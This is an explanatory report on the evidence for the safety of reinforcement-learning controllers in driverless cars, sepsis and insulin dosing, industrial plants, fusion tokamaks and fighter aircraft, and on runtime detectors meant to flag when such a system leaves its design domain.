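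Some evidence suggests that Waymo's performance transfers from one area to another. Its injury-crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. But none of these areas has much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to operate without drivers in Denver, and it has announced plans for London and Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It is also adapting its software to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

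Moving to freeways is a larger change because a car at 65 miles per hour has about 3.4 times the kinetic energy it has at 35, so the same mistake can do far more harm. Waymo had too few freeway miles to include them in its comparison. Its record is good evidence for continuing service on city streets in the five areas, provided that the company deals with known hazards, but weak evidence for opening in a snowy city or returning to freeways.

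### What simulation can add

Simulation can test a rare hazard thousands of times without waiting for it to occur. To turn the results into a risk per mile, an engineer needs to know how often each hazard occurs:

risk = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often the car meets hazard i per mile, and pᵢ is the chance that the encounter ends in a death. Road data can supply f and simulation can supply p. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once in a million miles, and one such encounter in 1,000 is fatal, the hazard contributes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Estimating p takes perhaps 100,000 simulated encounters, while observing the same deaths on the road would take billions of miles.

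The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulator is. If simulated cameras detect the pedestrian 0.3 seconds too early, more runs will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error. Developers can check realism by recreating real encounters they did not use to build the simulator, then comparing the simulated braking, sensor readings and outcomes with the real ones. This check applies only to the conditions it covers, so a simulator that reproduces dry streets in Phoenix must be checked separately for snow.

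Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids mistakes people make. But human crashes cannot show whether it makes mistakes that people seldom make, such as driving off with a pedestrian trapped under the car. If nobody has thought to simulate a hazard, a risk estimate based on simulation treats its risk as zero. Waymo maintains that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because they reveal situations that simulation and human supervision can hide.

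## How has reinforcement learning fared in medicine, industry and aviation?

Engineers have used RL to cool data centres, run part of a chemical plant, shape the plasma in an experimental fusion device and fly a fighter jet with safety pilots on board. None of the published accounts of this work reports an injury. In medicine, most of the evidence comes from old patient records and simulated patients, and very few people have received a dose that an RL policy chose. Engineers could try the industrial policies on real equipment because they could monitor the policies and switch them off, which is much harder when a policy is treating a critically ill patient.

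### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection causes organs to begin to fail. Intensive-care doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors differ widely in how much they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented an RL policy that recommends doses of both.

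The team took the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital and used 80 per cent of them for training. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables such as heart rate and laboratory results, and used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 groups, which are the states. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end and is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if not.

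The team used a simulated intensive-care unit instead of experimenting on patients. To build it, they counted how often each action in each state led to each of the other states, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and used the frequencies as transition probabilities. They then computed the policy with the highest expected return in the simulation.

For the main test they used 79,073 stays in other American hospitals, with survival to discharge as the outcome. They estimated the value of the policy at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' own decisions at 56.9. Leaving out the discount, a value V corresponds to a death rate of

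(100 − V) / 200

or about 22 per cent for the doctors and 8 per cent for the policy. A change in the doses of two familiar treatments would have prevented nearly two-thirds of the deaths. By the team's own account, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed, so the size of the claimed benefit is itself a reason to examine how they estimated it.

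### Scoring a policy that has treated nobody

The patients in the records received what their doctors chose, and researchers have to work out from those outcomes how a different policy would have done. This is off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight that multiplies one ratio for every decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

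Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors take it, and T is the number of decisions. The estimate counts patients more heavily when their treatment resembles what the new policy would have given. In the weighted version, the estimated value is Σwᵢ·Gᵢ / Σwᵢ, where Gᵢ is patient i's return.

Because the ratios multiply, a few patients can dominate the result. Suppose 1,000 patients each go through 20 decisions. For 999 of them every ratio is 1, so each has a weight of 1. For the last patient every ratio is 1.5, so the weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, which is 77 per cent of the total. If that patient survives and the other 999 die, the estimated value is +54, which corresponds to a death rate of only 23 per cent.

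A policy that always picks a single action makes this problem worse, because one disagreement with the doctors sets the patient's weight to zero. If doctors agree with the policy 70 per cent of the time, only about 1 per cent of patients with 13 decisions will match it throughout. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using the same Boston records and their own sepsis policy. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with any weight.

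The AI Clinician's team avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the policy takes its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and splits the remaining 1 per cent evenly among the other 24. Every patient then keeps some weight, but often very little. If a patient received an action that doctors choose 40 per cent of the time but the policy does not recommend, the ratio for that step is about 0.0004 / 0.4, which reduces the patient's weight to about a thousandth of its previous value.

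The estimator can also favour a plainly bad policy. In one test by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. The estimator gave weight only to patients who had received neither treatment, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same problem in the AI Clinician's published results. The AI Clinician's developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues also objected that the evaluation skips the hard cases. If the policy disagrees with the doctors about a very sick patient who then dies, the death counts against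 the doctors but hardly affects the policy's score.

A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients and so isn't comparable with the other scores. They argued that if the same bias had shaped the AI policy, it would have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They added that importance sampling provides little evidence about whether the doctors or the policy were right in any disagreement.

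The reply shows that the policy had not simply learned to withhold drugs. But it concedes that the estimator can give a high score to a policy no doctor would accept, and the 84.5 came from the same estimator. The point about disagreements weakens the claim further, because any benefit over the doctors must come from decisions where the policy and the doctors differ.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended their simulated intensive-care unit by running 2.5 million virtual patients through it under the doctors' policy. Of these, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent of real patients. This tests the simulation on the decisions for which it has the most data, but the AI policy depends on rarer ones. In 237 of the 750 states, 5 per cent or fewer of the doctors' decisions matched the policy's recommendation.

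Jeter and colleagues also objected to rewarding the policy for survival alone, which they thought would keep it from learning how vasopressors affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival, and that trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths. Their reply is persuasive on this point, because although a reward for blood pressure would be easier to learn from, a policy could earn it by giving too much vasopressor.

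The four-hour steps are a stronger objection, because vasopressors act almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor starts the drug, so the averaged record may show normal pressure and a vasopressor. A policy could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

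Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician and presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their policy recommended no treatment. As Komorowski and colleagues said, this is weak evidence against the original AI Clinician, because Jeter and colleagues' version used one-hour steps, a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

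Gottesman and colleagues inspected policies trained on the same kind of data and found other faults. Some policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm overrated the rarely tried alternative, as offline RL tends to do. The recommendations also depended on chance. When the researchers reran the clustering with 100 groups and different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatments.

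Gottesman and colleagues also undermined a more intuitive argument for such policies. The AI Clinician's team reported that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and that deaths rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman's group drew similar curves for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and all three had the same U shape. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses will appear to save the patients whose doctors gave similar doses.

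*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician's model, simulated individual patients and compared them with the real hospital records. This revealed problems that an average over thousands of patients would have hidden. In some cases, the model predicted that a patient would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a large dose of vasopressor, which doctors would find implausible.

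Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the system was fit for use, and in their reply they called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Three of them, Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, also co-wrote both critiques led by Gottesman. The later critique, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), warns that a policy may fail at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment have changed. In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues, who included members of the original team, defined four hazardous situations in sepsis care and reported that the AI Clinician made fewer dangerous recommendations than doctors in three of them. This check is useful for known hazards, but it too used old records.

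### Newer dosing studies

The largest recent sepsis study covers a narrower decision: whether and when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the vasopressor doctors usually give first. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an RL policy on data from 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested the policy on data from 628 more patients at the same hospitals and 10,217 at 227 other hospitals.

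The design addresses several objections to the AI Clinician. The policy has two actions instead of 25 and works in hourly steps, and its reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. In the outside hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients and at a lower dose of norepinephrine, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. The odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors had acted as the policy recommended. In a group where 40 per cent would otherwise die, that would mean about 35 per cent dying, a much more believable effect than the one claimed in 2018.

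The result is still an association in old records. Kalimouttou and colleagues again used weighted importance sampling, and shorter time steps add more ratios to each patient's weight. They also adjusted for differences between patients and ran several checks for hidden causes, but a doctor may delay vasopressin for a reason missing from the records. Hospitals also differ in when they add the drug. Doctors at the California hospitals added it when norepinephrine reached about 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while those in the Pittsburgh group waited until about 0.6. A policy moved from one group to the other would therefore be applied to patients at a different stage of treatment.

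Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study does not show RL to be better than clinicians at these decisions (*Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*). She took it as support for starting vasopressin earlier, which guidelines already favour. Hospitals could test earlier treatment without RL, and a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic compares early with standard timing (FindATrial, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*). If early treatment proves better, doctors will have a good reason to give the drug sooner, but still no evidence that a learned policy should choose the time for each patient. The policy's developers plan to introduce it in clinical settings and then expand nationally (HospiMedica, *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*).

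Other dosing research has similar limits. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a systematic review of dosing methods for a drug that prevents blood clots, cites a study of 28,232 patients in which each 10 per cent increase in agreement between doctors' dosing and an RL algorithm was associated with a 6.78 per cent improvement in the time patients spent in the target range. This study, too, compared patients whose doctors happened to agree with the algorithm with those whose doctors did not. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* applies RL to surgery with a policy that recommends fluids and vasopressors to protect the kidneys. A broader review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, calls for prospective validation before anyone deploys such methods.

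Few trials have given people doses chosen by an RL policy, and those trials have been small. In 2014 Brett Moore and colleagues used RL to control the anaesthetic propofol in healthy volunteers, and reported accurate and stable sedation. In 2023 Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested insulin recommendations on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no control group, and hospital care alone often lowers glucose, so it shows the method is feasible but not how much it helped. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned patients to either an RL dosing policy or ordinary care.

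A trial would also have to measure what doctors do with the advice. In 2023, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations for sepsis patients. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. The patient then receives a mixture that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone, and off-policy evaluation of the policy does not measure the effect of that mixture. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues examined the less direct effects of such advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

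### Insulin doses for unfamiliar patients

Diabetes is easier to simulate than sepsis, because researchers have good equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a diabetes simulator to test whether a policy that is safe for one patient is also safe for another. They compared eight constrained RL algorithms, which maximise reward subject to a safety limit, across three age groups and three kinds of diabetes care (type 1 with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one). The policies recommended insulin doses and meals.

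Each policy trained on a single virtual patient. On that patient, seven of the eight algorithms met both of the study's safety targets, which were to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre for more than 80 per cent of the time and keep a clinical risk index below 5. On nine unseen patients, none of the eight met either target. The seven that had succeeded kept glucose in range for two to three fewer hours a day, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points.

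A list of operating conditions would probably miss this shift. The new patients had the same diagnosis and age group, but they absorbed and responded to insulin differently, and the policy could not observe this directly. A developer could narrow the gap by training on hundreds of virtual patients instead of one, but a real hospital would still treat people unlike any of them.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a runtime safety layer that predicts the glucose curve for each candidate action and discourages actions that would take glucose out of range. The table shows the percentage of time in range with the shield, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

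| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5 (+4.7) | 95.1 (+13.5) | 80.0 (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6 (+8.1) | 93.0 (+14.2) | 81.8 (+4.5) |
| CRPO | 83.8 (+7.8) | 86.5 (+8.0) | 85.6 (+11.8) |
| PCPO | 35.1 (−0.1) | 43.6 (+2.0) | 45.1 (+2.9) |

The gains of 13 to 14 points that the study highlights occurred in type 2 patients with a pump, for two algorithms that were already fairly good. PCPO produced poor policies, and the shield could not fix them because it chooses among actions the policy proposes. In type 2 patients without a pump, three of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range for longer but made it swing more, which carries its own risks.

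All of this evidence comes from simulation. The shield's predictor also learned from the simulator that generated the patients, so its forecasts should be more accurate for them than for a real person who eats an unannounced meal or falls ill. Kwon and colleagues say both events could invalidate the predictions. Today's automated insulin pumps rely mainly on hand-designed control algorithms.

### Cooling data centres and running a distillation column

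Industrial plants have long used automatic control, so a learned policy can take over one part of an installation that already has limits, alarms and operators. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had neural networks recommend cooling settings to data-centre staff. By August 2018 a newer system was setting them directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the one predicted to use the least energy while staying within the safety limits.

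Google added several safeguards to this system. The system discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain and checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local controller then checked them again. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings as a result. Operators could switch back to the ordinary automation at any time, and the software switched back automatically if something went wrong. Over about nine months, savings in cooling energy grew from 12 to around 30 per cent as the system collected more data.

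Google said in 2018 that the system was running in several data centres, but that does not show how widely it is used now. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google described live experiments with the building-equipment company Trane, in which RL cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. The safety evidence is Google's report of no harmful failure in a system with several layers of protection, so it reflects those layers at least as much as the learned part.

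The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has used RL in a setting where mistakes could be more dangerous. For 35 days in January and February 2022, its algorithm controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The algorithm had to keep the liquid at a suitable level while making the most of waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Standard controllers had not managed this, so experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. These operators were an unusually good fallback because taking over meant returning to their normal work.

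Yokogawa trained the policy in a plant simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it. ENEOS Materials adopted it permanently in 2023 after about a year of operation. According to the companies, it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. That year is better evidence than the original 35 days because it included seasonal change, a known source of distribution shift. It provides less evidence about how the controller would handle rare faults such as a blocked pipe or a failed sensor. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its RL controllers were also running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with lower use of steam and chemicals.

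Most of these results come from companies that sell or use the technology, which have little reason to publish unsuccessful trials. The results show that RL can run for long periods inside a well-protected plant, but not how often such projects fail.

### Shaping a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used an RL policy to control one called TCV. The policy took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced plasmas of several shapes, as well as two separate plasmas at once.

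No human could step in at that speed, so the researchers limited the danger in other ways. A conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy at a fixed moment. Each experiment lasted at most a few seconds. If the policy lost control, the plasma would hit the wall and the shot would end. The impact could damage the machine but would not normally endanger anyone.

The team trained the policy entirely in a simulator they knew was inaccurate for some plasma conditions. They ended any training run that entered those conditions or exceeded the machine's limits, so the policy learned to stay where the simulator was reliable. A driving policy can't avoid poorly simulated situations to the same extent, because other people determine much of what a car encounters.

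In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used RL on a larger tokamak, DIII-D in San Diego, to avoid a particular instability. Their policy adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk of the instability below a threshold. DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in October 2025 to work on control for SPARC, a tokamak then under construction. RL in fusion remains experimental, and failures would be more expensive in a larger reactor, because its plasma would store far more energy.

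The safety of these installations comes from outside the learning algorithm. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that combine machine learning with control theory, lists no built-in guarantee of stability or safety for model-free RL, which learns a policy without a model of the system. Engineers can get guarantees by adding a model, a safety filter or a conventional controller, but those guarantees depend on their assumptions being true.

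### Learned agents in the cockpit

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA used it for 21 test flights with machine-learning agents, including agents trained by RL in simulators. In the first month, the agents flew for more than 17 hours. DARPA reported no major problems but found differences between the flights and the simulations.

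Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent. In September 2023 the aircraft manoeuvred against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA said the pilots never had to disconnect the agent in these encounters. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were 1.1 seconds from a collision at 2,000 feet, less than half the average takeover time for drivers. A pilot watching closely would react faster, but the main protection has to be a minimum distance that the agent keeps from the start.

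In a 2020 simulated contest organised by DARPA, an RL agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot partly by flying straight at the opponent at close range. Pilots' training rules forbid this because of the risk of collision, but the contest did not enforce them. The X-62A teams later had to make their agents comply with these rules.

Twenty-one flights without an accident are encouraging but too few to establish a low accident rate. By the 3/n rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is about one accident in seven flights. The true risk was surely much lower, but the evidence for that is the use of safety pilots and the gradual build-up of the tests, not the agents' record.

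In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times under the control of Helsing's learned agent, Centaur, again with a safety pilot. The Gripen's flight-control software is separate from its mission software, so engineers can change an agent without touching the basic flight controls.

Small drones can show how RL controllers fail without safeguards, because nobody is on board. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues published results for Swift, an RL-trained racing drone. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. Human pilots can often keep flying after a crash, but Swift had not been trained to do so. Its vision system also needed lighting similar to that used in training, so a change in the light could take it outside its design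 domain even on the same course.

Civil aviation has adopted a related method under much tighter limits. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation from a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters, much as the AI Clinician's team calculated doses from a model of sepsis. But the motion of aircraft is far better understood than the course of sepsis, and the main result of the calculation is a fixed table that engineers can test at length before use.

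### Speed, boundaries and a way back

The table compares the settings. "Real use" means that the policy's actions reached a real machine or patient.

| Setting | How bounded the domain is | How soon an error can do harm | Safe fallback | Real use and reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis drugs | Poorly: patients and hospitals vary | Minutes to days | Doctors can resume usual care, but no neutral state exists | None for the AI Clinician in its published study; old records only |
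| Insulin | Partly: known equations, but bodies vary | Within hours | Usual dosing; sugar for low glucose | Small trial in 2023; the 2026 benchmark is simulation only |
| Data-centre cooling | Well | Minutes | Ordinary automation | Months of operation; no injuries reported |
| Distillation column | Well, apart from faults | Minutes | Operators and plant safety systems | More than a year; no injuries reported |
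| Tokamak | Well, within a planned experiment | Milliseconds | End the experiment | Short experiments; no injuries reported |
| Fighter aircraft | Partly: controlled airspace, but another aircraft manoeuvres | About a second | Safety pilot | Test flights; no injuries reported |

Whether a policy is safe to try depends on the consequences of failure as well as the speed of the system. The tokamak has the fastest dynamics in the table, but its researchers could accept a failure because the likely result was a lost experiment. Sepsis develops far more slowly, so a doctor has time to think, but every choice carries risk. Stopping a vasopressor can kill a patient, as can giving too much, and it may take days to find out whether a dose was wrong.

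Controllers are also easier to evaluate when results come quickly or trials can be repeated. An operator can see within hours whether a distillation column is stable, and a tokamak can run many similar experiments. In intensive care, each patient provides one outcome after a dozen or more decisions, and a patient who dies might have died under any treatment. A bad policy is therefore hard to detect even after it has set doses for many people.

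Driverless cars face a wider range of situations than a controller in an industrial plant, an error can injure someone within a second, and their fallback, stopping, can itself be dangerous. Successful industrial trials are therefore weak evidence that a similarly trained policy would be safe in traffic.

Medical researchers could start with a much smaller domain, an approach that worked in industry. Gottesman and colleagues recommended policies that stay close to what physicians already do, partly because researchers can evaluate them on more patients. In a first trial, a policy might adjust one drug by a small amount in stable patients, with a doctor approving each change. Such a policy could not deliver the benefit promised for the AI Clinician, but a randomised trial could show whether it helps patients.

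## Can a system detect that it has left its design domain?

A vehicle can check whether it is within the conditions its maker declared, such as speed, road type and weather, as long as it can measure them. Detecting a situation that nobody listed is much harder. Some detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions well in simulation. But at the settings researchers usually test, they would interrupt a drive many times an hour, and their alarms often come too late to prevent harm. They also measure how unusual a situation is, which is a poor predictor of whether the policy is about to make a mistake.

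### Monitoring the declared conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements with declared limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the task for automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must classify each condition correctly, recognise from the results that it has left its ODD, and then manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. The paper treats some exits as inevitable on open roads.

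Classifying the conditions is often the least reliable step. Speed is easy to measure, but judging the density of fog from a camera image may take another learned network. Tesla's visibility detector missed common conditions such as glare.

Fixed limits can also make a system leave and re-enter its ODD repeatedly when conditions fluctuate around them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a system that requires humidity below 90 per cent and a network delay of no more than 250 milliseconds. Engineers can prevent repeated crossings by setting separate limits for leaving and returning, so that the car leaves its ODD at 90 per cent humidity and returns only below 85 per cent. If the car fails to detect an exit and a component then breaks, its ability to stop safely may depend on luck.

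A monitor of this kind would not stop the taxi in the earlier flooded-lane example, because the company's ODD does not mention standing water. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking the ODD from two other tasks: detecting inputs unlike the training data, and detecting inputs that the model gets wrong. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a network that reads traffic signs. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to go off when that sign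 appears.

### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

The simplest approach is to use the network's own confidence, but a network can be confidently wrong. Suppose it classifies patches of an image as either road or vehicle, and gives a sheet of floodwater a raw score of 6 for road and 1 for vehicle. The usual formula turns these scores into a probability of

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 99.3%

for road. The two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, and "water" is not an option.

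One method of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection trains an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Training brings their outputs close together in familiar scenes, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Suppose five policies approach a wet street and propose to brake at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 metres per second squared, a standard deviation of 0.06. In front of a flooded lane they propose 0, 0, 1, 4 and 6, and the standard deviation rises to 2.4, which triggers an alarm. Engineers can also raise an alarm when an ensemble of value functions, which estimate the return from each state, disagrees.

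An ensemble misses errors that its members share. If the training data lead all five policies to treat deep water as wet asphalt, all five will choose to drive on. Angelos Filos and colleagues, who also released the CARNOVEL tests, developed an ensemble planner. Hodge and colleagues report that it could detect some shifts and query an expert driver about what to do, but they consider such ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime.

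Another method measures distance in the network's feature space. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. The engineer records the features of the training images, calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new image with features z by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If a feature averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, and varies independently of the others, a value of 18 adds 16 to the score. The score can detect a strange object or texture even when the network is confident. It fails when a new object produces feature values similar to those in training, as deep water might if the network responds mainly to a dark, shiny surface.

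A third method checks whether the world responds to the policy's actions as it did in training. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested it on an emergency-braking policy trained by RL in the CARLA simulator. Every tenth of a second, the policy received the car's speed and the estimated distance to an obstacle, then braked or accelerated. A second network learned to predict the next state from the current state and action. In familiar conditions its errors should average out to zero, so the detector calculates

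τ = D̄ / (σ / √T)

where D̄ is the average error over the last T steps and σ is the usual size of the errors. A further network estimates σ for each situation, because some moments are harder to predict than others. A large τ, positive or negative, indicates that the car or its surroundings have changed.

Gardille and Ahmad made the car accelerate 10 per cent harder than in training, which caused some collisions. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.82 on this change and 0.93 in hard rain at sunset, which made the perception network overestimate the distance to the obstacle. However, the test became reliable only after more than 50 steps, or five seconds. Small changes take time to detect. For example, if the average error is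 a quarter of σ, τ reaches 2 after 64 steps.

Prediction error also misses unfamiliar places where everything moves as expected. The taxi approaching the flood would slow down and steer as predicted until its wheels reached the water.

These detectors are learned systems too, so they can fail outside their own training conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method on the grounds that each would need its own safety assurance and operational design domain.

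### Alarms that come in time

A good AUROC does not show that a detector prevents harm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (*Can you trust your Agent?*, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm trained by RL to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 trials under familiar conditions. The researchers then changed the box in five ways, ran 100 trials with each change, and counted the trials in which the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They replayed each of these trials to find the last moment when freezing the arm would have prevented the fall.

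| Change | Successful trials | Trials with a fall | Falls that freezing could prevent | Caught in time: state distance | Caught in time: sequence prediction | Caught in time: dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
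| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 18% | 32% | 29% |

All three detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.90 for recognising that something had changed. But on average they gave the alarm in time for only 52 to 65 per cent of the preventable falls, and their false-positive rates were 81 to 85 per cent. Many of the false positives were presumably alarms about a box that was unfamiliar but did not fall. Detection also depended heavily on the kind of change. A distance measure can immediately detect the unusual position of a box near the edge, but a heavy box looks normal until the arm lifts it.

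Newer detectors score higher, but part of the apparent progress may come from how researchers test them. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. Eight detectors flagged faults in runs that had none, because their scores drifted during a run and made the later part look abnormal. In an earlier test by the same group, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the team compared each moment with the same moment in a normal run.

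With this correction, the best detector in the 2026 comparison reached 0.958. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat more complex detectors on standard RL tests, using two simple statistics and about one six-hundredth of the computation.

The review by Hodge and colleagues does not pool results, but the studies it describes suggest that no detector is best everywhere. One comparison of several methods for images found that none performed best across all datasets and models. Another group used a large vision-language model to detect unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. The model was over 90 per cent accurate, but the researchers had to give it the names of the unfamiliar classes, so this approach is little help with a hazard nobody has thought of.

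### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a car is outside its design domain for one second in 10,000. Its detector checks once a second, catches 99 per cent of the seconds outside the domain and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. A million seconds of driving, or about 278 hours, contain 100 seconds outside the domain, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 seconds produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

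99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

and the car raises about 36 false alarms an hour. The best detector tested by Mittag and colleagues would do worse. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of abnormal moments, it also flagged 12.8 per cent of normal ones, which would mean about 460 false alarms an hour at one check a second.

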